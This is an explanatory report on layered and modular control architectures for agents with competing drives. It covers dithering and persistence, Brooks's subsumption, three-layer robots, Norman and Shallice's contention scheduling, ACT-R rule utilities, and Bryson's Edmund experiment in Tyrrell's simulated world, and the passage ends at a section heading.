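# Layered and modular control architectures for artificial agents with multiple drives

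## Why does an agent with several drives need a control architecture?

A control architecture is the fixed organisation of components that turns an agent's perception, memory and drives into action. Roboticists design such architectures to run machines, and cognitive scientists to model human thought. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, in *Symbolic Architectures for Cognition*, treat the architecture as a fixed frame within which thinking takes place, while the agent's knowledge changes from moment to moment. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, estimated that there were around three hundred architectures and reviewed 84. This report refers often to ACT-R and Soar, which appear in most earlier surveys.

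A drive is an internal variable whose strength pushes the agent toward one kind of behaviour, as hunger pushes toward feeding and thirst toward drinking. Two drives can conflict because they share one body. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, describe the general form of this selection problem as two or more competing systems seeking a restricted resource at the same time. A system that detects food and a system that detects threats can both run at once, but they cannot both steer the same legs. Systems conflict only over the resources they share. Most people can walk and chew gum at the same time because the two activities use different muscles. Systems can also compete for limited cognitive resources.

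Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, described a zebra that is short of food and water and within sight of a predator. It has to choose between grazing, walking to the water hole and standing still to avoid detection. Tyrrell also described this as a problem of allocating time, because the zebra has to fit all of its needs into a day. He distinguished choosing an action from perception, which comes before it, and from motor control, which carries the action out.

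Arbitration is the procedure that settles which drive, module or controller determines the action. It compares saliences, where salience is the strength of a candidate action's bid for control at a given moment. Salience differs from drive: for Redgrave and colleagues, the salience of feeding depends on whether food is around as well as on the animal's energy reserves. An arbiter can compare feeding with escape only if both saliences are expressed in a common currency. After arbitration, the winning action must still reach the effectors, meaning the legs, wheels or grippers, and the losing actions must be kept from reaching them. Action release is the step that lets a prepared or selected action reach the effectors.

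Designers divide the rest of a controller into layers or modules, and often both. A layer is a level of control that can act on its own and that other levels can override or bias. Obstacle avoidance makes a good layer because it can keep a robot from hitting walls even when nothing else is running. A module is a specialised component that does its own processing and communicates through a limited interface. For example, a vision module might pass on only the name and position of what it has recognised.

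A drive is different from a goal or a reward. A goal is a state that the agent is trying to bring about, such as standing at the water hole. An agent can be thirsty without having formed such a goal, and a single goal can serve two drives if food and water are side by side. A reward is a signal that follows an action and changes how the agent chooses next time. An agent can have drives without rewards. The mechanisms that Tyrrell compared, for example, responded to internal needs and outside stimuli, but none of them learned.

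An agent's drives could compete without a central selector if each inhibited every other, so that the strongest suppressed the rest. Redgrave and colleagues objected to the number of links this requires. A full network of *n* drives needs *n*(*n* − 1) links, while a central selector needs only 2*n*, one to it and one from it for each drive. With three drives, both designs need six links. With ten, the network needs 90 and the central selector 20, and an eleventh drive would add 20 links to the network but only two to the selector. They also argued that a separate selector is easier to maintain, because an engineer can change how the agent feeds without risking a change in how it switches between drives.

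Some experimental evidence supports imposing structure. In *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection*, Bryson reported that a hierarchical reactive controller outperformed fully parallel ones in Tyrrell's simulated animal world, where many goals conflict. The result comes from one simulated world. A network of mutual inhibition is also an architecture, so the practical choice is which organisation to use.

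### Food and water twenty steps apart

An example shows why picking the strongest drive at each moment is not enough. Food lies at one end of a path and water at the other, 20 steps apart. Each step adds 1 to both the agent's food deficit and its water deficit. Each bite reduces the food deficit by 5, and each sip reduces the water deficit by 5. Eating and drinking take no time. The agent dies if either deficit reaches 100, and it starts at the food with a food deficit of 30 and a water deficit of 28.

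One version of the agent always acts on the larger deficit. It takes a bite, which reduces the food deficit to 25. The water deficit of 28 is now larger, so the agent leaves for the water. After one drink, the food deficit is larger again, and the agent heads back to the food. Another version stays at each source until it has eliminated the corresponding deficit.

| Steps walked | Place | Serves the larger deficit: food/water on arrival | On leaving | Stays until sated: food/water on arrival | On leaving |
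|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Food | 30/28 | 25/28 | 30/28 | 0/28 |
| 20 | Water | 45/48 | 45/43 | 20/48 | 20/0 |
| 40 | Food | 65/63 | 60/63 | 40/20 | 0/20 |
| 60 | Water | 80/83 | 80/78 | 20/40 | 20/0 |
| 80 | Food | 100/98 | dead | 40/20 | 0/20 |

Each crossing raises the combined deficit by 40, and the first agent reduces it by only 5 before leaving again. It dies at the food, even though it followed its rule correctly at every step. The second agent settles into a loop in which neither deficit exceeds 40. Even if each bite and sip also took a step, the highest deficit in that loop would be 54, and the agent would survive.

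The first agent dithers, switching between activities so often that it completes none of them. According to Redgrave and colleagues, this happens because the behaviour in control starts to satisfy the need behind it, so its salience drops below that of a close rival, which then takes over. Their remedy is persistence, some extra support for whichever behaviour currently has control.

How much extra support the agent needs depends on how much its deficits grow when it switches. Suppose it leaves only when the other deficit is ahead by a set margin. A round trip adds 40 to each deficit, so the agent needs eight bites or sips per visit to keep the deficits from growing over time. With a margin of 10, it takes four per visit, and both deficits still rise by 20 per round trip. With a margin of 20, it takes eight. In this world, the margin must be at least as large as the amount one crossing adds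 to each deficit.

Too much persistence is also harmful. Suppose the food runs out when the agent has a food deficit of 5 and a water deficit of 20, and the next food is 40 steps away. If the agent goes there to finish its meal, it arrives with deficits of 45 and 60. With a food deficit of only 5 left to clear, it would have done better to go and drink.

Rohlfshagen and Bryson (2010), in *Flexible latching*, tested almost exactly this trade-off. Their simulated agents had two urgent behaviours, eating and drinking, and two others, grooming a companion and exploring, that ran only when neither food nor drink was urgently needed. Each need had an energy store that lost 0.1 units per time step and gained 1.1 with each bite or sip. When a store fell below 200, the agent went to refill it. "Unlatched" agents stopped as soon as the store was back at 200, while "latched" agents continued to a higher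 level. The latch size was the gap between the two levels.

In runs of 5,000 time steps, unlatched agents averaged 443 steps of eating and 443 of drinking, and never groomed or explored. A latch of 10 units did not help, which fits the fact that the longest journey in their world used up 21.2 units. With a latch of 100, the agents explored for 2,037 steps. None of the agents died, because Rohlfshagen and Bryson had set the refill level high enough to prevent it, but dithering kept agents from doing anything besides eating and drinking.

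Rohlfshagen and Bryson then interrupted the agents partway through feeding or drinking and forced them to look for another source. Agents with a strict latch of 100, which always continued until the store was full, explored for 1,119 steps with one interruption per behaviour, 57 with three and none with five. Agents with a "flexible" latch, which reconsidered their priorities when interrupted, explored for 1,723, 1,458 and 1,222 steps in the most successful setting. The gain was smaller in a less contrived world with randomly placed food, where exploring rose from 689 steps to 1,289 and grooming did not change significantly. Flexible agents still lost time with every interruption, so the researchers recommended that designers keep the number of competing high-level motivations small.

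Interruption matters for safety as well as efficiency. Redgrave and colleagues expect even a fairly weak sign of danger to stop an animal from eating or drinking. The margin required for a switch should therefore depend on which drives are competing. Thirst should have to exceed hunger by 20 before the agent leaves its food, but the drive to escape a predator should need a much smaller margin.

An agent must also be opportunistic, which conflicts more directly with persistence. If an agent on its way to eat comes to a puddle on its path, it should stop for a couple of sips, but an agent fully committed to food would walk past. In *Defining the Action Selection Problem*, Tyrrell (1992) found the same weakness in several well-known mechanisms, including the classic drive model, which serves whichever drive is highest. These mechanisms first pick one need and then pick the best action for that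 need alone, so they cannot find compromises. In the zebra-like scene that opens his thesis, food worth 0.8 lies to the west, while food worth 0.6 and water worth 0.6 both lie to the east. An animal that is both hungry and thirsty may do better to go east, but it will go west if it attends only to hunger. Only a mechanism that weighs both needs when choosing an action can find the better option.

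### The parts that ACT-R and Soar share

Some part of the agent has to implement switching margins and exceptions for predators. The cognitive architectures ACT-R and Soar share much of the machinery. In 2017 Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom described what they saw as the common ground among such architectures and called it a standard model of the mind. Researchers now call it the Common Model of Cognition, and *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) describes it as an evolving community consensus with sixteen assumptions about how the parts work.

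There are only a few parts. Perception turns sensory input into descriptions. Working memory holds the agent's goals, intentions and current picture of its situation. Declarative memory stores facts and past experiences for the long term, and procedural memory stores knowledge of how to act. A motor system converts commands into movement. According to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022), the modules and the connections between them are fixed, so learning can change what the memories contain but not how the modules fit together.

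Procedural memory usually consists of production rules. Each rule pairs a condition with an action and can fire when the condition matches working memory. The action changes working memory or sends a command to another module. For example, the agent on the path might have a rule to take a bite if food is within reach and the water deficit is less than the food deficit plus 20.

Rules interact with each of the other modules only through its buffer, a small store through which the module exchanges information with the rest of the system. For example, a rule can request a fact by placing a partial description of it in the buffer for declarative memory, and the module later puts the matching fact there. Buffers also hold status reports such as "busy" or "failure", which rules can read but not change.

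All of this runs in a repeating cycle. According to *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (2025), procedural memory tests the contents of working memory on each cycle and selects a single action. The modules work in parallel, but this central constraint of one action per cycle forces behaviour into a sequence. In models of humans, a cycle takes about 50 milliseconds.

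Each cycle selects an internal action, which may or may not lead to movement. Suppose the agent has finished eating and its perception registers both deficits. On one cycle, a rule fires because the water deficit is much larger than the food deficit, and it requests the location of water from declarative memory. Some time later, the location, the far end of the path, arrives in the buffer. On the next cycle, another rule matches that location and sends the motor system a command to walk. The two selections take about 100 milliseconds in total, plus the retrieval time, and only the second makes the agent move.

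The cycle keeps the agent from selecting two internal actions at once, but it does not prevent dithering. At 50 milliseconds per cycle, an agent makes twenty selections a second, so it has 1,200 opportunities to abandon a one-minute meal. Persistence has to be designed into the architecture or learned, for instance as a margin in a rule's condition or a goal that stays in working memory until the agent reaches it.

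ACT-R and Soar differ within this shared frame. Laird points out that ACT-R's working memory consists entirely of a fixed set of buffers, whereas Soar's can grow without limit and its buffers are only one region of it. In each cycle, ACT-R selects one production rule, while Soar selects an operator, a candidate action that separate rules propose, evaluate and apply.

The Common Model has no component for hunger, thirst or fear. *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (2024) would add emotion, which indicates how recent this work is. The model's proponents say on USC ICT's *2017 Symposium* page that researchers have usually not yet agreed about what the model leaves out, and that what is missing can still be important. In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord charged the model with a glaring omission and questioned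 whether the evidence that researchers have converged on the rest was good enough to support the project.

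## How do layered architectures decide which layer controls the body?

A layered robot controller, unlike the central cycle of ACT-R and Soar, can run several layers at once. Each layer can move the wheels, so the architecture needs a way to select which layer's commands reach the motors.

Roboticists turned to layers because an earlier design kept failing. Until the mid-1980s, most of them built controllers as a chain in which sensors fed a model of the world, a planner used the model to produce a plan, and an execution system carried it out. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes two problems with this design. Planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready. And if one step had an unexpected result, the robot went on to the next step even though the plan no longer fit the situation. Gat calls one symptom "running researcher syndrome", because somebody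 had to chase the robot to press its emergency stop.

### Subsumption

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes a controller divided by behaviour. Level 0 is a complete controller for the simplest ability, avoiding contact with objects. Level 1 adds wandering, and level 2 adds heading for distant places that look reachable. Brooks planned further levels for building maps, noticing changes and making plans. Each layer links sensing to action, so level 0 can run the robot by itself, and the designer never has to alter it when adding the next level. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture.

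Each layer consists of small modules connected by wires. A module is a finite state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state in response to its inputs. The modules share no memory, and a message is lost if another arrives before the module has read it. A higher layer can suppress an input to a module in a lower layer, replacing the normal message with its own for a set time. It can also inhibit a module's output, blocking its messages for a set time without replacing them. The lower layer keeps computing throughout.

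Brooks's robot had a ring of twelve sonars. At level 0, one module treated every detected object as a repulsive force and added up the forces. If the total was large, another module sent a command to turn and move away. A separate module sent a halt signal whenever something was directly ahead. Level 1 picked a new heading about every ten seconds and adjusted it to avoid obstacles, using the forces level 0 had calculated. It sent the result to the turning module, where it suppressed level 0's command to move away. Level 2 looked for a corridor of free space and sent headings towards it. These suppressed the random headings from level 1 but still passed through level 1's avoidance module, which steered the robot around anything in the way.

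With only level 0 running, the robot found an open space and stayed there, and two people could herd it through doorways by walking towards it. With level 1 added, it set off on its own after a few seconds. With level 2 added, it headed for the far side of the room and made detours around people who walked in front of it. The robot had spent only a few hours in trials, in a laboratory and a machine room.

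Brooks concluded that a mobile robot needs no central control module. The connections between layers determine which one controls the robot. Where a higher layer has a suppressing connection, any message it sends replaces the lower layer's message, which otherwise gets through. If a higher layer is too slow to produce a result, the robot therefore falls back on simpler behaviour that still makes sense. Which layer has priority can also differ between connections. None of the higher-level connections Brooks describes overrides the halt signal, so the lowest layer can still halt the robot when it is about to hit a wall.

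### A robot that needs to recharge

Brooks listed the ability to change priorities among the requirements for a robot. In his example, a robot is inspecting railway tracks when it hears a train, and getting off the tracks becomes far more important than inspecting them. Fixed wiring makes this requirement hard to meet. Suppose that level 2 of Brooks's own robot now steers towards a charger whenever the robot detects the charger's beacon. The designer has to decide in advance which layer suppresses the other, this one or wandering.

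| Battery, with the beacon in range | Best action | If charging suppresses wandering | If wandering suppresses charging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Wander | Goes to the charger | Wanders |
| 10% | Go to the charger | Goes to the charger | Wanders until the battery is flat |

Each wiring is right at only one of the two battery levels, because the wire carries a heading but no information about how much the robot needs to charge.

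The obvious fix is to let the charging layer send headings only when the battery is below 30%. This works well enough for two drives. It also moves the judgement of urgency from the wiring into a module, as a threshold the designer chose in advance, so the robot behaves the same way at 29% as at 2%.

That matters when the robot docks. Level 0 steers the robot away from the charging station because it is a solid object, so the charging layer has to suppress avoidance over the last half metre. Suppose somebody steps up to the station at that moment. At 29% charge, the robot should back away and return later. At 2%, it may not have enough charge to return, so it would do better to stop and wait. A fixed suppressing wire pushes it forward in both cases. The designer could write extra conditions for docking, but each new drive would then need conditions covering the existing drives, as in a network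 of mutual inhibition.

Hartley and Pipitone, whom Gat quotes, ran into similar trouble when they experimented with subsumption on real robots. They found that a low level should sometimes override a higher one, and that upper layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones. A small change to a low-level behaviour could therefore force them to redesign the whole controller.

Bryson's *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture* describes a problem with Herbert, a robot that collected drink cans. When Herbert reached for a can, its arm blocked its camera. With no can in view, the searching behaviour could take over from the grasping behaviour. A timer fixed this by letting one behaviour switch off the others for a fixed period. This gave Herbert a crude form of persistence, so it no longer responded only to what it could currently sense. However, according to Gat,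 there is no record of Herbert ever completing a can retrieval without a fault.

### Three-layer robots

In Tooth and Rocky III, two robots built around 1990, the higher layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of replacing their results. Gat reports that both robots collected small objects and brought them back in dozens of trials without failing. But giving them a different task required rewriting the control program.

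At least three groups solved this problem at about the same time, more or less independently, by splitting the control system into three parts, which Gat calls the controller, the sequencer and the deliberator. The controller connects sensors to motors through fast feedback loops, such as one for following a wall. The sequencer chooses which loops run and with what settings, and changes the choice when something goes wrong. The deliberator does slow work such as searching for a route, and the robot may switch behaviour several times before the deliberator finishes.

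Gat divides the work according to what information each part has to store. The controller keeps almost no record of the past, so it cannot act for long on outdated information. The sequencer stores a record of past events, and the deliberator makes predictions. Gat also wants the controller to detect its own failures so that the other two parts can recover from them.

This division would help the robot with the low battery. The deliberator could estimate that the trip to the charger from one room will use 12% of the battery, and the trip from another 27%. To arrive with 8% in reserve, the sequencer would then send the robot to charge when its battery falls to 20% in the first room or 35% in the second. The programmer still has to write the rule that compares charging with everything else, because the three-layer design does not supply one.

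Systems with these three parts differ in which one is in charge. In 3T, the deliberator produces plans and the sequencer carries them out. In ATLANTIS, Gat's own system, the sequencer is in charge and queries the deliberator when needed. Gat notes that the two arrangements can be mixed. Bryson found the deliberator-led arrangement more common but doubted that it was better, partly because several 3T projects had used only the lower two layers.

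The layer that chooses the task is also separate from the layer that can stop the wheels. In a 1993 contest, Gat's robot Alfred had to find its position in a maze, search for a coffee pot and deliver it. Its controller always ran a safety routine that slowed the robot near obstacles and stopped it when a collision was imminent, whatever the sequencer had chosen. When an obstacle was straight ahead, however, the controller had no basis for turning left or right, so a routine that Gat assigns to the sequencing layer chose the direction. Alfred was the only robot to complete the event, although it could not detect a coffee pot and had to be told when it was near one.

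### Biasing a competition

*Attention to Action* (Norman and Shallice, 1980) proposes a model of human behaviour in which the upper level issues no commands. Its basic unit is the schema, a stored program for a well-learned activity such as braking a car. Each schema has an activation value, which serves as its salience. This value rises when the situation matches the schema's trigger conditions or when a larger schema containing it is running, as driving contains braking. It falls when a competing schema inhibits it, for instance because both need the same hand. A schema takes control when its activation passes a threshold. Norman and Shallice call this process contention scheduling.

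Contention scheduling can run routine behaviour on its own. Norman and Shallice added a supervisory attentional system for actions that are new, poorly learned or dangerous, or that need planning. This system can raise or lower the activation of schemas, but it cannot select one. Motivation acts in the same way over longer periods, favouring schemas that serve long-term goals.

In one everyday slip collected by the psychologist James Reason, for example, a man goes into his garage to get the car out but puts on his gardening boots instead. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the sight of the garage gives the boots schema an activation of 0.65 and the car schema 0.5. While the man is paying attention, the supervisory system raises the car schema by 0.2 to 0.7 and lowers the boots schema by 0.1 to 0.55, so he gets the car out. If something distracts him, this bias disappears, the car schema returns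 to 0.5 and the boots schema to 0.65, and he puts on the boots. These numbers are invented and leave out the inhibition between the two schemas, which would widen the gap between their activations.

The competition among schemas therefore makes the final selection. The supervisory system can control the outcome with a bias large enough to override the triggers, but it must act through the same activation values as every other influence. In this theory, a selected schema keeps running even if its activation drops, until it reaches its goal, something switches it off, or it loses a resource it needs.

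Reason's diary studies offer some support for the idea that slips happen when the supervisory system is busy elsewhere. Cooper and Shallice (2000), in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, report that 35 volunteers recorded just under one slip each per day. The volunteers typically rated how distracted they had been at the time as 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Schwartz and colleagues, who studied patients with brain injuries, objected that most slips occur in routine activities, which the theory says can run without supervision. They suggested that the fault could lie inside the routine system.

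The original theory was stated only in words, so nobody could check whether it would produce organised behaviour. Cooper and Shallice built a computer model of it, with activations between 0 and 1 and a selection threshold of 0.6, and had it prepare coffee. They had to add a lot to the theory, including explicit goals for each schema. The intact model carried out the steps in a sensible order. When they damaged it, it made the same kinds of error as patients such as HH, who put oatmeal into his coffee mug nine times over 28 recorded breakfasts. The match was qualitative, so it shows that the theory can work but doesn't rule out others.

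Norman and Shallice's theory describes people, but it resembles some robot controllers. Bryson compares it to ATLANTIS because in both, the slow, deliberate level acts only when the routine level needs it. In *Contention Scheduling*, Andronache and Scheutz examined whether robots could use the mechanism directly.

### Features that four traditions came to share

Bryson's review, written around 2000, compared four traditions of building agents: behaviour-based robots that followed Brooks's work; systems with two or three layers; architectures built on beliefs, desires and intentions, chiefly the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which picks from a library of ready-made plans; and Soar and ACT-R. She reasoned that developers keep what works, so a feature that several communities adopt under the pressure of real use is probably useful.

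She found them converging on three features:

- modularity, which makes the parts simpler to build
- hierarchical action selection, which narrows the options and sets priorities when modules conflict
- a system that monitors the environment in parallel, so that a danger or an opportunity can redirect the agent

Each tradition initially lacked at least one of these. Behaviour-based robots had modules that responded quickly, but their designers struggled to organise longer tasks and began adding hierarchy and fixed sequences. PRS grew out of a planning project whose robot could not react in time, so the designers of PRS let new information interrupt a plan. When Soar's developers moved it into changing, real-time environments, they had to let programmers specify sequences of steps explicitly.

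Bryson acknowledged that this kind of evidence can mislead. A useless feature can spread because it belongs to a successful architecture, and an architecture can survive because a large community supports it. Some of the convergence may also be imitation, since by her own account the success of behaviour-based robots had influenced all the newer architectures. Bryson had also designed her own architecture with all three features, which she tested directly against a rival.

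### Bryson's experiment in Tyrrell's world

In Tyrrell's simulated world, a small male animal has to find water and three kinds of nutrition, escape cats and birds of prey, and avoid hazards such as cliffs and poisonous food. It also has to groom, sleep in its den at night, and find and court mates. It usually misperceives anything not right next to it, unless it rears up to look around, which exposes it to predators. Its score is the number of times it mates in its life, which lasts ten days at most.

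Tyrrell had tried five mechanisms in this world and judged the best nearly optimal. It was the Extended Rosenblatt and Payton architecture (ERP), his own extension of a robot controller. ERP is a network in which every need stays active all the time. Activation flows from needs such as hunger through intermediate nodes to individual actions, such as a move to the north-east, and the network chooses only at the end, by comparing those actions. It can therefore find a move that serves two needs at once. It also penalises options that are far away or poorly remembered.

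Bryson's architecture, Edmund, selects actions by working down a hierarchy. At the top is a list of drives in a fixed order of priority, each with a trigger. On every cycle, Edmund selects the highest drive whose trigger is satisfied, follows one branch of the plan beneath it and carries out one basic action. It ignores most other information until the next cycle. In an early version, the drives were, in order of priority, fleeing from predators, mating, going home in the evening, looking around for predators, using food and other resources, and sleeping. Once going home or looking around had run, it was suspended for at least five cycles so that the drives below it could run.

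This is a fixed order of priority, like the one that failed for the robot with the charger. It works better here because the triggers change with the situation, so fleeing takes control only when the animal senses a predator. But the order does not change with the strength of each need, so an animal that smells a mate pursues it however hungry it is. This barely lowers the score in a test that counts matings. Bryson's first version did nothing except pursue mates and lived for less than half a day on average, but it still mated slightly more than twice per life. That was enough to beat Tyrrell's best version of a well-known network by Pattie Maes, in which activation spreads between actions without a hierarchy.

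Bryson then improved the controller by watching how the animal failed. For example, cats often killed it while it was freezing to avoid detection, so she stopped it from freezing when a cat was near. She also ran 4,400 trials with random settings for six thresholds, most of which governed the animal's response to predators. She retested the best few settings 800 times each, and the best of these raised the average score by 25%.

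The final comparison covered 6,600 trials. Tyrrell had written four versions of his world: a standard one, one with altered perception, one with poorer navigation, and one with less reliable movement and different energy costs. Bryson ran both architectures in all four, then repeated the runs with much less food. The critical ratio below is the difference in score divided by its standard error. Values above about 2 or below about −2 are conventionally significant, and a negative value means ERP did better.

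| World | Usual food: Edmund | ERP | Critical ratio | Scarce food: Edmund | ERP | Critical ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 3.95 | 8.17 | 4.77 | 15.01 |
| Altered perception | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.1 | 3.56 | 2.46 | 9.59 |
| Poorer navigation | 9.67 | 8.16 | 5.73 | 10.79 | 4.56 | 27.6 |
| Altered movement and energy costs | 11.23 | 13.38 | −6.58 | 10.74 | 12.53 | −5.47 |

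With the usual amount of food, Edmund beat ERP by 11% to 19% in three worlds and lost by 16% in the fourth. Across all four, Edmund averaged 8.51 and ERP 8.31, a difference that was not significant (critical ratio 1.36). With scarce food, Edmund's overall lead was significant, and in the world with poorer navigation it mated more than twice as often as ERP. However, Tyrrell had built ERP for the original amounts of food, so these results may partly reflect how well ERP's settings carried over.

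Edmund was also much simpler. It had 26 thresholds, only six of which differed from a few standard values, while ERP had 339 nodes and 264 weights. Bryson argued that simplicity was the main advantage, because finding a good design is the hardest part of building an agent and a simpler controller is easier to get right. Her results support a modest version of this claim, that an agent can ignore much of the available information, give up most compromises between its needs, and still do about as well as one that considers everything at once.

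These results do not show that hierarchy was the reason Edmund beat ERP. ERP is also a hierarchy, but it postpones every choice to the end. Tyrrell had earlier found that ERP beat a cruder selective design, a simple drive-based controller that chose one need first. Edmund also differed from ERP in its priority list, triggers and pauses, and Bryson acknowledged the advantage of having tuned it over thousands of runs with ERP's score as a target. To isolate the effect of hierarchy, she would have had to change only that feature and tune both designs the same amount.

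Bryson defended using a simulation because she could run Tyrrell's own code for ERP and confirm his published results, and because she knew of no robot experiment with as many competing goals. But the four worlds are versions of one program with one animal and one measure of success, and changing energy use and movement was enough to reverse the ranking. An animal scored on how well it balanced all its needs might require a different order of priorities, and a fixed order might work badly for it. Tyrrell's program also handled the animal's navigation and left out learning, so the scores don't show how either architecture would perform if it had to learn which needs matter most.

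## How does ACT-R choose one action from many modules?

ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational) is a program for building models of human thought. It settles conflicts in one place, whereas Brooks's robot settled them wherever one layer's wire overrode another's. Every command to the eyes, the hands or memory comes from a production rule, and only one rule can fire at a time. When two drives call for different actions, ACT-R chooses between them by selecting which rule fires next.

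### One cycle, step by step

*An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes separate modules for perception, movement, goals and declarative memory. Each module puts its results in a buffer as a chunk, a small record such as "circle, on the left". A buffer can hold only one chunk (Zhang, 2012, *Using Computational Cognitive Modeling to Validate and Advance Multitasking Theories*). The goal buffer holds the current goal. Most rules have a condition on this buffer, which keeps rules for other tasks from matching.

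In *Threaded Cognition*, Salvucci and Taatgen (2008) trace the cycle through a simple task. A circle appears in one of three positions on a screen, and a person responds with the finger assigned to that position. At the start, the goal buffer holds the goal of doing the task, and the visual module has detected a new object. ACT-R compares all its rules with the buffers at once. One rule matches because the goal is right, the visual module is free and the visual buffer is empty. The rule takes 50 milliseconds to fire and sends the visual module a command to identify the object. According to Laird, ACT-R sends such commands straight to the module without first placing them in the buffer.

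The visual module works for the next 85 milliseconds, and no rule matches during that time. At 135 milliseconds, the module places a chunk in its buffer recording that the circle is on the left. A second rule now matches, because the buffer contains this chunk and the hand is free. It has fired by 185 milliseconds, and the hand module starts to press with the index finger. The second rule also empties the visual buffer, which makes room for the next result.

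### Why rule selection is a bottleneck

Although the modules work in parallel, a rule has to request each piece of work, and another rule has to pick up the result. If the visual and hearing modules finish at the same moment, one result must wait 50 milliseconds while the rule for the other fires. This delay can occur even when two tasks use different senses and limbs.

Each module also handles only one request at a time. Salvucci and Taatgen note that waiting for a busy module usually causes a longer delay than waiting for a rule, because moving a hand or finding an object can take much longer than the 50 milliseconds a rule takes.

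ACT-R's limit of one rule per cycle is a design decision. Zhang contrasts ACT-R with EPIC, an architecture with similar modules for perception and movement, in which any number of rules can fire on one cycle. EPIC can do more at once, but two rules may send incompatible commands, and the modeler has to prevent that. In ACT-R, a rule for eating and a rule for fleeing can never command the legs on the same cycle, but the architecture still needs a way to select which one fires first.

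### Choosing among the rules that match

Each rule has a utility, a learned number that estimates how much the rule is worth. On every cycle, ACT-R adds random noise to the utility of each matching rule and fires the rule with the highest total. The probability that rule *i* fires is approximately

P(*i*) = exp(U*i* / (√2·*s*)) / Σ*j* exp(U*j* / (√2·*s*))

where the sum runs over all the matching rules and *s* sets the amount of noise. Belavkin and Ritter (2003) write the same equation with a single noise "temperature" τ, where τ² = 2*s*².

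Suppose two rules match, with utilities of 5 and 4, and *s* is 0.5. Then √2·*s* is about 0.707. The better rule contributes exp(5/0.707), or about 1,177, and the other contributes exp(4/0.707), or about 286. The better rule therefore fires with probability 1,177/1,463, or about 80%. With *s* at 0.1 it would fire 99.9% of the time, and with *s* at 1 only 67%. Only the gap between the utilities matters, so utilities of 105 and 104 would give the same percentages.

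Noise causes mistakes, but Taatgen, Lebiere and Anderson point out in *Modeling paradigms in ACT-R* that it also leads the model to try its weaker strategies occasionally, which lets it detect whether one of them has improved. There is some evidence that people choose in a similar way. In *Control in Act-R and Soar*, Johnson (1997) cites an experiment by Anderson, Kushmerick and Lebiere in which people spread their choices over the available moves according to how much each was worth, instead of always picking the best one.

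### How utilities change

Older versions of ACT-R calculated a rule's utility as U = PG − C. P is the estimated probability that the rule will lead to the goal, G is the value of the goal, and C is the expected cost, measured in time. In an example from Belavkin and Ritter, G is 20. One rule succeeds half the time at a cost of 5, so its utility is 5. Another succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of 10, so its utility is 8.

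The better rule depends on the goal's value, G. If G were 10, the quick, unreliable rule would have the higher utility, at 0 versus −1. The two rules are equal at a G of 12.5. Hunger could therefore raise G, making a starving agent prefer the slow but reliable way to get food. But G is a global setting, so raising it because the agent is hungry would also change how the agent looks for water.

The newer version learns utility directly from rewards. Stewart, in *Introduction to ACT-R*, gives the rule as

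U ← U + α(R − Δt − U)

where R is the reward, Δt is the time since the rule fired and α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. R − Δt is what the rule has just earned. Each reward moves the utility part of the way towards that amount, and α sets how far.

Suppose one rule sends the agent to a bush and another sends it to a tree. Both have food worth a reward of 10, but the agent reaches the bush in 5 seconds and the tree in 6. With α at 0.2 and a starting utility of 0, the bush rule's utility rises to 1 after the first meal, 1.8 after the second and about 4.5 after the tenth. With enough meals, the two rules' utilities settle near 5 and 4. With *s* at 0.5, the agent then picks the bush about 80% of the time. A rule that fires only a second before the food arrives would settle near 9, because the delay subtracts only 1 from its reward.

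An experiment by Lovett and Anderson supports the idea that people keep a record of how well a strategy has worked. Volunteers built a stick of a given length out of shorter and longer ones. For example, they could make a length of 125 by adding 55, 55 and 15, or by starting with 250 and subtracting the same three pieces. They preferred a first move that brought them closer to the target length, and also the strategy that had succeeded more often. According to Johnson, these two effects were independent, which fits ACT-R's assumption that a rule's record doesn't depend on the situation in which the rule fires. The experiment tested an older version of ACT-R, but each rule still has a single utility under the newer learning method.

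### Three ways to add hunger

A single utility causes trouble for an agent with drives, because food is worth more to a hungry agent than to a full one. Standard ACT-R, like the Common Model, has no component for drives, although Laird lists other modules, including one for estimating time and some that researchers have added for particular tasks. In *ACT-R*, Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2019) expected future additions to the architecture to include emotions and physiology. Until a modeller adds a module for drives, hunger has to act through reward, utility or the contents of a buffer.

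Reward is the simplest of these, since the modeller can make each bite earn more when the agent is hungrier. But a reward arrives only after the agent has acted. Suppose the eating rule has a utility of 5, the drinking rule has a utility of 4, and the agent has just become full, so that another bite earns nothing. The agent still chooses to eat 80% of the time. With α at 0.2, one useless bite lowers the eating rule's utility to 4, and a second lowers it to 3.2, so the agent then chooses to drink 76% of the time. When the agent gets hungry again, it will usually drink first, because the eating rule's utility is still 3.2. The utility lags behind the agent's current hunger because it reflects how hungry the agent was at past meals.

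A modeller could instead have hunger raise the utility of every eating rule for as long as the hunger lasts. This would work immediately, but the modeller would have to alter the selection mechanism itself, because production rules can't read a utility or change one directly. Laird classes utility as metadata, information that the architecture keeps about the agent's knowledge, and describes a "wall" between the metadata and that knowledge.

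The remaining option is to put the agent's deficits in a buffer, where rules can test them like any other chunk. An eating rule might then require a food deficit above 50. This approach takes effect on the next cycle and does not change the selection mechanism. However, like the robot's 30% battery threshold, the condition is either met or not, so the rule treats deficits of 51 and 95 the same.

The modeller could combine buffers with learned utilities by writing one eating rule for a very hungry agent, another for a slightly hungry one and a third for one that is nearly full. The agent would learn a separate utility for each rule from meals eaten in that condition, so it would not have to relearn the value of food every time it got hungry. However, it would need more rules, and would learn each rule's utility from fewer meals.

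### Persistence through the goal buffer

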